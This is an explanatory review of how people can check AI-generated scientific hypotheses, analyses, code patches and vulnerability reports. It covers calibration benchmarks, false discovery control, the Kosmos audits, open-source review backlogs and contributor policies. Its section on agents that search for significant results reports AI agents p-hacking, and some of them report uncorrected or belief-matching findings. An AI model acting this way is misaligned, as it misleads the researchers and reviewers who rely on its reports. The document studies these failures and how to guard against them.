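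Early and late scores were only weakly related for individual ideas as well. For the AI ideas, excitement scores from before the work had a moderate negative correlation with those from afterwards. The ideas all concerned prompting, and the model that generated them is now very old, so the drop may differ in size for current systems. The later scores are also opinions, though the reviewers had results to base them on.

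### Predicting the result

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) compared models' judgements directly with measurements. Its benchmark has about 96,000 biological hypotheses that experiments had already tested, such as that a certain drug makes a certain gene more active in a line of cancer cells. For each hypothesis, the model receives up to 16 results from other experiments, many on related drugs, genes or cells, and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true.

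Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would rank the true one higher about 75% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. Their actual probabilities were much less useful. The researchers measured these with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *θ*, which is 1 for true and 0 for false:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - \theta_i)^2$$

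Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Neither model did significantly better than that. Half of the hypotheses in the benchmark are true, but the models mostly gave probabilities that were too low. This may be less of a fault in practice, because a randomly chosen drug probably has little effect on most genes. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their probabilities a little but made their rankings worse.

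Training on outcomes improved both the rankings and the probability estimates. The best version of the researchers' model, built from a small Qwen model, ranked 82% of pairs correctly and had a Brier score of 0.177. When they trained it on two types of experiment and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed on a sensible scale, but it lost much of its ability to rank pairs. A laboratory would probably need past results from its own field to train a filter like this.

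Evidence from AI research is similar. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), models such as o3 did no better than chance at predicting which of two ideas would work better, while a system trained on past results was right 63.6% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) offers 11,488 pairs of ideas with known outcomes for this kind of training.

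Open questions about experiments are harder. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models and a group of experts could predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models got 14–26% of the 405 questions right and the experts about 20%, but the experts were better at judging which of their predictions to trust. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they considered least predictable and 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed around 20% regardless of their stated confidence. Unlike these models, an expert could therefore identify some experiments that are hardly worth running because their results are predictable.

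*ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) reports better results on 45 papers about materials. Given only the topic and research question, GPT-5.4 scored about 0.70 out of 1 for matching the published findings. But GPT-5 graded the predictions, and the benchmark describes each paper's findings as evidence against a null hypothesis, which helps any model that always expects an effect.

Even an imperfect ranking can help a laboratory choose what to test. Suppose that 3 of 30 proposed drugs would work and there is money to test five. Five drugs chosen at random would include an average of 0.5 that work. If a ranking puts the working drug first in 75% of pairs of one working and one non-working drug, its top five would include about 1.3 that work, assuming the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. On average, most of the five drugs would still fail, and more than half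 of the working ones would remain untested.

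## How can many hypotheses be tested without accepting too many false ones?

An AI agent can test a hypothesis on existing data in minutes, so a laboratory with a suitable dataset can test every candidate instead of choosing a few. But when most candidates are false, even careful tests produce many false findings.

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. Each test gives a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The laboratory accepts a hypothesis when its p-value is 0.05 or less, a 5% *significance level*. The tests have 80% *power*, meaning they detect 80% of real effects.

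On average, the laboratory accepts 40 of the 50 true hypotheses and 47.5 (5%) of the 950 false ones, so more than half of its findings are false. The precision formula gives the same result, with power as the true acceptance rate and the significance level as the false acceptance rate.

### The false discovery rate

A simple remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, the laboratory would accept only results with p-values of 0.00005 or less. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but it misses most of the real effects.

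Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a more lenient standard in 1995. The *false discovery rate* is the average share of findings that are false, counted as zero when there are no findings. Their procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where *q* is the false discovery rate that the laboratory will tolerate. The laboratory then accepts the *k* hypotheses with the smallest p-values.

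For example, suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.014, 0.030, 0.045 and five above 0.1, and *q* is 5%. The limits for the first five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so the laboratory accepts the first three hypotheses, even though the second p-value, 0.012, is above its limit. Without correction it would have accepted five, and with Bonferroni only one.

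The table shows roughly what each rule would give for the 1,000 hypotheses, assuming independent tests whose results follow a bell curve.

| Rule | True hypotheses accepted | False hypotheses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| P-value of 0.05 or less | 40 | 47.5 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, *q* = 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, *q* = 5% | 14 | 0.7 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 5 | 0.05 |

A laboratory that plans to follow up its findings would probably prefer the second row, because 20 of the 22 findings are real and few further experiments would be wasted.

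### Agents that search for a significant result

These guarantees require valid p-values, and a p-value is valid only if the results did not influence the choice of test. If an agent tries 20 independent analyses of data that contain no effect, the chance that at least one gives a p-value of 0.05 or less is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A reader who sees only the best analysis will think the chance was 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can't fix this, because a laboratory that applied it to the best p-value for each of 1,000 hypotheses would be correcting for 1,000 tests when the agent had run 20,000.

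Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often agents report a significant result when there is no real effect. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, in which the programme had no effect on any of nine outcomes, such as earnings and health. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the participants and the details of the analysis. Agents reported a significant result 54% of the time with Claude Opus 5.5, 74% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, 88% with GPT-6.1-Sol and 98% with GPT-6-Luna.

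The request put some pressure on the agents to find something, but also encouraged them to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. All the agents except Luna corrected nearly all of their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, typically more than 300. But no agent ever gave the corrected value as the p-value of its main finding.

Reviewers can rarely detect such a search from the final report. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), each agent fitted 100 versions of an analysis and reported one. The researchers gave the agents opposing beliefs, for example about immigration, and each agent tended to report a result that matched its belief. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports. Human experts reviewed 40 of the reports, three to each, and for 31 of them at least two of the three experts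 found no major error.

When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment, assigned beliefs still swayed Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the original study, but not Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. However, Luna reported false findings 98% of the time when asked for a compelling finding, so a model that resists one kind of pressure may still give in to another.

### Fixed plans, held-out data and full logs

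The simplest protection is *preregistration*, which means recording the hypothesis and the planned analysis before anyone, including the agent, sees the data. A false hypothesis then has the intended 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% significance level.

Preregistration is harder when a language model does the measuring, for instance by classifying texts. The researcher can try many prompts on the model and then register the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that the researcher can't have tried prompts on it in advance.

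A plan fixed in advance can still include wrong choices. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested the same six hypotheses on one set of stock-market data and disagreed in much the same way human teams do. A laboratory could preregister several reasonable plans and report every result, which is practical now that each analysis costs little to run.

Using *held-out data* lets the agent explore freely. It searches one half of the data, chooses one analysis and runs it once on the other half. Gunsilius and colleagues' results suggest that this would work. When they reran the programs that Luna had chosen in similar trials on fresh data with no effect, only 4.1–5.9% of the results were significant. The programs were sound, and the false findings came from choosing among them by their results. The disadvantage is lower power, since a test with 80% power on all the data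 has only about 51% on half of it.

The held-out half also stops being an independent test once it influences what the agent reports. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports this fault in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. When choosing what to report, both systems favoured experiments that scored well on the test data, even if they scored poorly on the other data.

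Full logs make such faults easier to find. An LLM auditor that read only the finished papers correctly judged whether they had this or a similar fault 51% of the time, which is close to guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time.

Logs also record how many analyses the agent ran, but correcting for that number doesn't fully restore the guarantee, because the agent might have run different analyses on slightly different data. In one case, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the model on samples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194.

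They propose a different correction for cases where there are no fresh data. They draw many smaller samples from the original data and let the agent start again on each. If *p* is the reported p-value, then

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = p \times \frac{\Pr(\text{agent picks this analysis, given a p-value of } p \text{ or less})}{\Pr(\text{agent picks this analysis})}$$

In a study of immigration and support for welfare, Luna picked its original analysis in 79 of 500 samples with a p-value at least as small as the one reported, and in 32 of another 500 samples with a larger p-value. Correcting for this difference raised the reported p-value from 0.012 to 0.030.

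In the simulated trials with no effect, the method cut Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5%, but it needed 640 extra runs per analysis. In trials with a moderate effect, it detected the effect 49.5% of the time with 240 extra runs, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance. Preregistration needs fewer runs and detects more real effects whenever the researcher knows what to test.

### Adding up evidence with e-values

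Scientists often want to see one test's result before deciding whether to run another. With ordinary p-values, stopping as soon as the result is significant increases the number of false findings. *E-values* allow this kind of stopping. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

An e-value is like the payout on a £1 bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that give no profit on average if the null is true. Staking the whole payout on each new bet multiplies the e-values together. If the null is true, the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most 1 in 20, so a tester can reject the null at the 5% level if the product is 20 or more, whenever they stop testing.

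Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, used e-values in POPPER, a system of AI agents named after Karl Popper. One agent designs a test that could refute the null hypothesis. Another runs it and computes a p-value, which POPPER converts into an e-value. One formula for this is

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

P-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.05 become e-values of 5, 2.5 and 2.24. After two tests the product is 12.5, below the 20 needed to reject the null at the 5% level. The third test raises it to about 28, so the null is rejected. Any p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1 and reduces the product. The drawback of this flexibility is that a single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 or less to reach 20.

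Multiplying is allowed only if each test is valid given the ones before it. In symbols, if the null is true, then for every *t* between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr(p_i \le t \mid \text{earlier tests}) \le t$$

Running the same test twice on the same data would break this condition. A p-value of 0.01 would be counted twice, as 5 × 5 = 25, which is enough to reject the null even though the second test added no evidence. POPPER's design agent sees the names of the tables and columns in a database but not the data, to keep it from choosing tests by their likely results.

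#### Irrelevant tests

A test must also bear on the hypothesis. Suppose an agent is testing the hypothesis that a gene controls the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. It might check whether the gene is more active in immune cells than in other cells. The gene could well be more active there even if it has no effect on interleukin-2, so a tiny p-value would count as strong evidence for a false claim. POPPER therefore has a language model rate the relevance of each proposed test and discards those that score too low.

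Huang and colleagues tested the system on published findings from six fields (DiscoveryBench) and on genes that may control the immune signals interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma. They made false hypotheses by shuffling the data and set the permitted error rate at 10%. The table gives percentages.

| Hypotheses | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | False ones accepted without the relevance check |
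|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench | 63.8 | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| Interleukin-2 | 58.0 | 8.2 | 34.0 |
| Interferon-gamma | 59.1 | 8.5 | 30.0 |

POPPER's error rates were close to or below 10% with the relevance check, but without it POPPER accepted about a third of the false hypotheses about immune signals. The mathematical guarantee therefore depends on a language model's judgement of relevance, which is somewhat lenient. The model rated 85% of a sample of tests as strongly relevant, while human raters passed 77%.

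The guarantee also depends on the agents' competence. These results are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. Misreading a p-value was the most common cause of the failures that the researchers analysed.

POPPER limits the error rate for each hypothesis, not the false discovery rate. If a laboratory used it on the 1,000 hypotheses above with 60% power and a 10% error rate, it would accept 30 true hypotheses and 95 false ones. Huang and colleagues leave control of the false discovery rate to future work. Until then, a laboratory with many unlikely candidates would need a much stricter threshold.

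### Kosmos and its two audits

Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, runs many analyses of one dataset. It works on a research goal for up to 12 hours, alternating between data analysis and literature searches (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*). An average run includes 166 data-analysis tasks and 1,500 papers, and ends with three or four reports. If each data-analysis task tested one false hypothesis at the 5% level, about eight would give a significant result by chance.

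One of the paper's seven discoveries shows the risk. While studying a DNA variant that may protect against type 2 diabetes, Kosmos tested whether any of 12 proteins that the variant might affect controls nearby genes. It found one, ATF3, with a p-value of 0.042. This is weak evidence if Kosmos did not correct the p-value for the number of proteins, because 12 independent tests with no real effects have a 46% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The scientists' follow-up supported a role for one of the nearby genes but did not address ATF3.

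#### The developers' audit

The developers had scientists check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports, without seeing the code or papers behind them. The scientists counted a statement as accurate if they could reproduce it or find support for it in the literature. By this standard, 79.4% of the statements were accurate:

| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
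| Claim from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |

The last figure works out to 11 of 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 34% and 80%. Each discovery contains about 25 claims, of which about five would be wrong at the overall rate. Mitchener and colleagues say Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

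An accurate statement in this audit can still be a false discovery, because a scientist who repeats the analysis on the same data will also find any chance pattern that Kosmos found.

#### The independent audit

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, November 2025) tested three Kosmos hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. It compared each result with a *null model*, which shows what the same analysis gives when there is nothing special to find. To build the null models, Nusrat and Nusrat repeated the analysis with thousands of randomly chosen genes or gene sets. The second hypothesis named two genes, so it has two rows in the table.

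| Kosmos's claim | Data | Random choices that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of five DNA-damage genes predicts the response of p53, a protein that reacts to such damage | 4 cell lines | 75.6% | Refuted |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns one group of genes down | 16 breast cancer cell lines | 34.1% | Not supported |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns another group up | The same 16 lines | 0.39% | Supported |
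| A 12-gene signature predicts the return of prostate cancer after treatment | 248 patients | 1.7% for ranking patients by risk, 37.4% for size of effect | Uncertain |

The 12-gene signature shows why a null model is useful. Its link to relapse had a p-value of 0.007 in an ordinary test, but more than a third of the random signatures had an effect at least as large, perhaps because many genes reflect how fast a tumour is growing.

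"Refuted" is too strong for the first claim. With only four cell lines, the two rankings would be identical or exactly reversed 8% of the time by chance, so even a perfect correlation could hardly have confirmed the claim. The data still give no reason to believe it, since the correlation was weak and in the wrong direction.

The support for CDO1 is also weaker than it looks. If the dataset covers about 20,000 genes, the 0.39% that do at least as well as CDO1 amount to about 78 genes. Kosmos had already used these data when it proposed CDO1, so it may have picked the gene because of the same correlation that the audit then confirmed. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused Kosmos's datasets and that new data would be better. A fair test would be to measure CDO1 in another set of breast cancer cell lines, with the analysis fixed in advance.

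## Can human reviewers keep up, and what do they require?

Each audit of Kosmos covered only a small sample of its claims. Reviewers also struggle to keep up with code, because checking a patch usually takes them much longer than an AI system takes to write it. Some open-source projects, which accept changes from anyone, now receive more AI-written patches and bug reports than their maintainers can read. The maintainers have responded by choosing whose work to read first and asking contributors to do more of the checking. Reviewers also miss a lot, even when they have time.

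### What reviewers miss

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 developers to review code that failed to check its input safely, a common security flaw. Sixty could not find the flaw even after being told it was there, a false acceptance rate of about 41%. In *Less is More* (2022), a later experiment with 150 developers, asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a flaw, while adding a checklist made no significant difference.

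Scientific reviewers miss serious errors too. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major errors into a medical paper and sent it to reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors, and training barely helped.

None of these experiments used AI-written work, which may be harder to review. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) argues that a reviewer often knows which parts of a program a colleague understands well, and can ask the colleague about anything odd. AI-written code looks equally confident throughout, so the reviewer can't tell where to look hardest. This argument draws on design work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43, and the study did not count the mistakes reviewers missed.

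AI advice can also make a reviewer less thorough. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 experts review programs, sometimes starting from a review by a language model. When they had the AI review, the experts mostly looked at the parts of the code it mentioned. It increased the number of minor problems they found but not the number of serious ones, and it saved them no time.

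Wrong advice from an AI can make experts less accurate. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) had 44 doctors with training in AI diagnose six written cases with a language model's advice available. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. Judging a hypothesis is a different task, but it also requires an expert to notice when a plausible argument is wrong.

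Two people who start from the same AI review may overlook the same problems. METR's study showed that experienced maintainers disagree about which patches to accept even without AI advice.

### The queue at Apache DataFusion

Apache DataFusion, a query engine that other programs use to search and combine data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. If all 500 were complex changes, reading each one once would take 250 to 500 hours by Toub's estimate.

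In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026), one of the project's maintainers, reports that the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. On some days the automatic tests took more than seven hours to start because so many other tests were waiting.

Lamb writes that much of the AI-written code is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, solves a problem nobody has, or treats a symptom and leaves the cause. People also make these mistakes without AI. But a short prompt to an agent takes almost no effort, whereas writing a patch by hand took enough to show that the author cared about the problem, which kept many pointless patches from reaching a reviewer.

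The maintainers now limit contributors who can't merge code to three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts. They decline work from unsupervised agents and close pull requests sooner if the author ignores questions or pastes in unedited AI replies. Tests of outside contributions now run on the contributors' own GitHub allowance, which cut the wait on the project's side to minutes.

In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb also lists which pull requests to review first:

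- those from people who use the software
- those from earlier contributors
- those that other contributors have approved
- those from GitHub accounts that are over a year old and have a reasonable history

All four can be checked without reading the patch. They probably raise the share of good patches among those that get a careful review, but a good patch from a stranger may wait a long time for one. Lamb admits that newcomers will find it hard to build a record, but thinks they were taking too much time from the people who keep the project going.

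Approval by another contributor is also a weaker signal than it used to be. According to Lamb, maintainers increasingly seem to approve patches because a coding agent did. Lamb has started reviewing approved patches before anyone merges them, and asks for changes much more often. Apache DataFusion's contributor guide says the project leaves major changes open for 24 hours after approval, which gives some time for this review.

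This second look has improved some patches a lot. One began with more than 1,200 changed lines, which made its effect hard to verify. The maintainers merged a 191-line version that made the change in the program's behaviour clear.

Another problem became clear only after several patches. Different authors had each added a special case to the code that plans subqueries (queries inside other queries). Each patch made a new query work but caused wrong results elsewhere. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and are working on a design that handles the general case. A reviewer who checked only whether each patch fixed the reported query could have accepted them all.

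### A maintainer who is glad of AI patches

Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for programs that display a text terminal, and has had a better experience. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm now involve AI. Early AI fixes in other people's copies of the library covered up symptoms and weren't worth merging. Over the past year, AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right, and people who would once have complained now send a patch.

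The patches still often take the shortest route to a passing test. Before reading a patch line by line, de Icaza runs the review tools in both Claude and ChatGPT. The tools regularly find design flaws, rare side effects and changes that would break other programs. Some of these problems would take hours to trace by hand. De Icaza then tells the contributor what to fix, or finishes the patch personally if the contributor has disappeared.

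De Icaza's account is one person's impression, without counts of good and bad patches, but it doesn't contradict Lamb's. De Icaza describes contributors who ran into a problem while using the library, the people Lamb wants to review first. SwiftTerm's queue also seems small enough for one person to make every final decision. De Icaza acknowledges that this would be hard in a large project with few maintainers.

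### More correct reports, and still a backlog

Better AI output doesn't necessarily reduce reviewers' workload, because people have to deal with correct reports too. Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, describes this in a comment quoted by Willison (2026). The kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then about ten a week as poor AI reports arrived. By spring 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them now correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Different people also began reporting the same bug, which had never happened before.

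Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) quotes an estimate that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, but some now get hundreds at once. Many submitters don't know enough to answer the maintainers' questions.

Project Glasswing shows the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to find security flaws in important software with its Claude Mythos Preview model. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than by finding them. Some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly, and serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

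Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source software on its public dashboard, as of 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 skipped the outside review and went straight to maintainers, and only 1,862 came from the reviewed group. Some confirmed flaws have therefore not yet been reported.

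Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws, though many reports were recent. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a separate tool for businesses, customers used Claude to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to open source's reliance on volunteers and its slower process for disclosing flaws.

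#### What counts as a valid report

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. However, they count a bug as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it, so this figure overstates how useful the reports are to maintainers. By May, reviewers had confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings that the model rated as serious, but agreed that only 62.4% were serious.

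VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that the project has achieved little, citing only 217 fixes and 1,654 duplicates. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 counts only findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while a higher figure, 629, counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. The higher figure is the fairer measure of how many flaws are gone. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, so it has an interest in the comparison, and Cornelißen runs a smaller AI scanning project.

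VulnCheck's figures for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are more worrying. Curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic and judged that 19 were not security flaws and the other six were minor ones, a precision of 24%. VulnCheck attributes these reports to OSS Scanner, a service that sends findings to maintainers without human review, so the result doesn't contradict the 94.2%. The published reports may also be worse than average, because curl now requires reports of low and medium severity to be made in public, while more serious ones can stay private.

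Anthropic launched its opt-in vulnerability-finding service in October because its reviewers could not keep up. By then, its models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and people had checked about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. For any other project, it would mostly move the backlog from Anthropic to the maintainers.

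### Checking the findings first

According to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), a GitHub and Microsoft pilot called Codename MDASH reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, reports that a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a specific fix, spending about two days on each project.

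By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes. A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick, one of the six projects, said that he or she normally needs 30 to 60 minutes to understand a security report before starting on a fix, and that the checked reports made this much faster.

The pilot's 56% fix rate is far above Glasswing's 12%, but the two aren't directly comparable because the pilot covered six projects that already received money from a GitHub security fund, while Glasswing had sent reports to 680 projects. It would also help to know how many of the findings the pilot discarded were real flaws.

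The pilot's main lesson may be that expert checking is hard to staff at scale. Two days of expert time per project is manageable for six projects, but 680 projects would take 1,360 working days, or more than five years of one person's work. Suggesting fixes without that checking would be risky, because many of the AI patches in 1Password's FLAWED study left the flaw open.

### What projects ask of contributors

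Projects that accept AI-written code mostly agree that a person must answer for it, but they differ in how the person must show that they do. Fedora, a version of Linux, sets out its rule in *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025), and webpack, a tool that packages code for websites, does so in its *AI Usage Policy*. DataFusion's rule appears in a draft that Lamb commented on under the username alamb. The Linux kernel and Ghostty, a terminal program, publish their own rules. CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) give advice that applies across projects.

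| Main demand | Where | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Linux kernel | A tag on the patch names the AI tool, and only a person may sign the patch off |
| Disclosure | Fedora | Contributors say so if AI produced a significant part, and are accountable for all of it |
| Disclosure and explanation | Ghostty | Contributors name the tool and say how much it did, and must be able to explain the change without AI |
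| Explanation | DataFusion | The author understands the main ideas from end to end, defends them in review and points out what is uncertain |
| Explanation | webpack | The author reads all AI output before asking for a review, and can answer questions |
| Demonstration | CNCF's advice | Reports without a working example of the attack get low priority |
| Tests and review | OpenSSF's guide | Every AI patch passes automatic tests and a human review before merging |
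| No AI-written fix | Godot | The project rejected a fix after its author disclosed using AI |

Reviewers can use disclosure to anticipate certain kinds of mistakes, but it depends on contributors being honest. The last row covers a small fix that de Icaza's team already used in its own copy of Godot, a program for making games. When a project rejects disclosed AI work, contributors have a reason to hide their use of AI or keep useful fixes to themselves. But a ban saves reviewers time, and de Icaza sympathises with large projects that want to protect their volunteers.

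Asking for an explanation addresses Lamb's complaint more directly, because someone who understands a change is more likely to know whether it solves a real problem. But a contributor can paste the reviewer's questions into a chatbot and send back the answers. Lamb reports getting replies within minutes that look like unedited AI output. The Apache Software Foundation's *Policy recommendations* also tell contributors to understand their code and be able to explain it, but let each project decide whether to require this.

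A demonstration is the easiest requirement to verify, since a maintainer can run it. It shows that the flaw exists, but the *PatchBench* results showed that a patch can stop one attack without removing the flaw. OpenSSF asks for tests and human review of every AI-written fix, partly because such fixes often treat a symptom and leave the cause. It also advises developers to confirm flaws in a separate step from finding them, because an AI agent that does both at once often dismisses real ones. Its guide recommends adding a permanent automatic check for every fixed flaw, so that nobody has to look for the same mistake again.

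A project with limited time could reasonably combine these demands by asking for the demonstration first, because it is quick to run, and for the explanation only if the demonstration works. Reviewers would then spend their time on the patches most likely to deserve it.

### Mathematics papers, journals and drug regulators

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. That count, like the low revert rate for Copilot's patches, is only a lower bound on mistakes, because few people could have read many of the papers by then.

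About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). For those, readers mainly have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. If a specialist needed a week for each of the roughly 400 manuscripts without such code, one person would take almost eight years to read them.

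Journals' rules resemble Fedora's. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks authors to disclose how they used AI and does not allow an AI system to be an author, because it can't take responsibility for the work. The human authors remain responsible for everything in the paper, including any false claims, but the rules don't require anyone to repeat the experiment. The teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin also say that a scientist would always be involved, according to Nature Asia.

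The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further for evidence about medicines. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on how companies should show that an AI model's output is credible enough to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company first defines the question and the model's role in answering it. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. It plans tests to match that risk, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that use.

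Suppose a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a model predicts which trial participants can safely go home after a dose. If doctors rely on the model alone, the risk is high and the company needs strong evidence that the model works. If every participant stays in hospital for monitoring regardless, a wrong prediction matters much less.

The draft does not cover the use of AI to discover drugs, so Robin's reasons for proposing ripasudil would not need to meet this standard. A company that wanted to sell the drug for macular degeneration would still need the usual laboratory and clinical evidence.

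## How reliable must a system be before its outputs need less review?

Under the FDA's draft guidance, a company needs stronger evidence when a wrong decision would do more harm. The same principle gives a formula for the acceptance threshold, the lowest probability of being correct at which a candidate can be accepted.

### The acceptance threshold

Suppose that accepting a correct candidate gains *B* and accepting a wrong one loses *L*, both compared with rejecting it. If the candidate is correct with probability *p*, accepting it gains *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is positive when

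$$p > \frac{L}{L + B}$$

If a wrong acceptance loses as much as a correct one gains, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% if the loss is nine times the gain, and to 99% if the loss is 99 times the gain.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how well language models make such decisions when *L* equals *B*. Each model could accept or decline nine programming contracts in turn, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. Each could solve about half of its tasks, so accepting only those would have earned about 50 cents per contract offered. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but the estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 accepted too many contracts throughout and made almost nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline about half of them and made a profit, though it stayed overconfident.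 These models are old, but anyone who puts an inflated probability into the formula will make the same mistake.

### Four cases

The ratios in this table are illustrative.

| Candidate | Cost of a wrong "yes" | Assumed *L* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A documentation fix | Some readers follow a wrong instruction until someone corrects it | *B* | 50% |
| A patch to login code | Strangers may get into users' accounts | 99*B* | 99% |
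| A hypothesis sent to a cheap cell assay | A few days' work and some materials | *B*/19 | 5% |
| A hypothesis used to justify a clinical trial | Patients take risks for nothing, and the money can't go to a better trial | 9*B* | 90% |

The threshold for the assay is low because one good lead may make up for many failures. The 90% threshold for the clinical trial should apply to the claim that justifies the trial, for example that the drug makes human retinal cells clear debris at a dose people can tolerate. Requiring a 90% chance that the drug will help patients would be unrealistic, because most drugs that enter trials fail.

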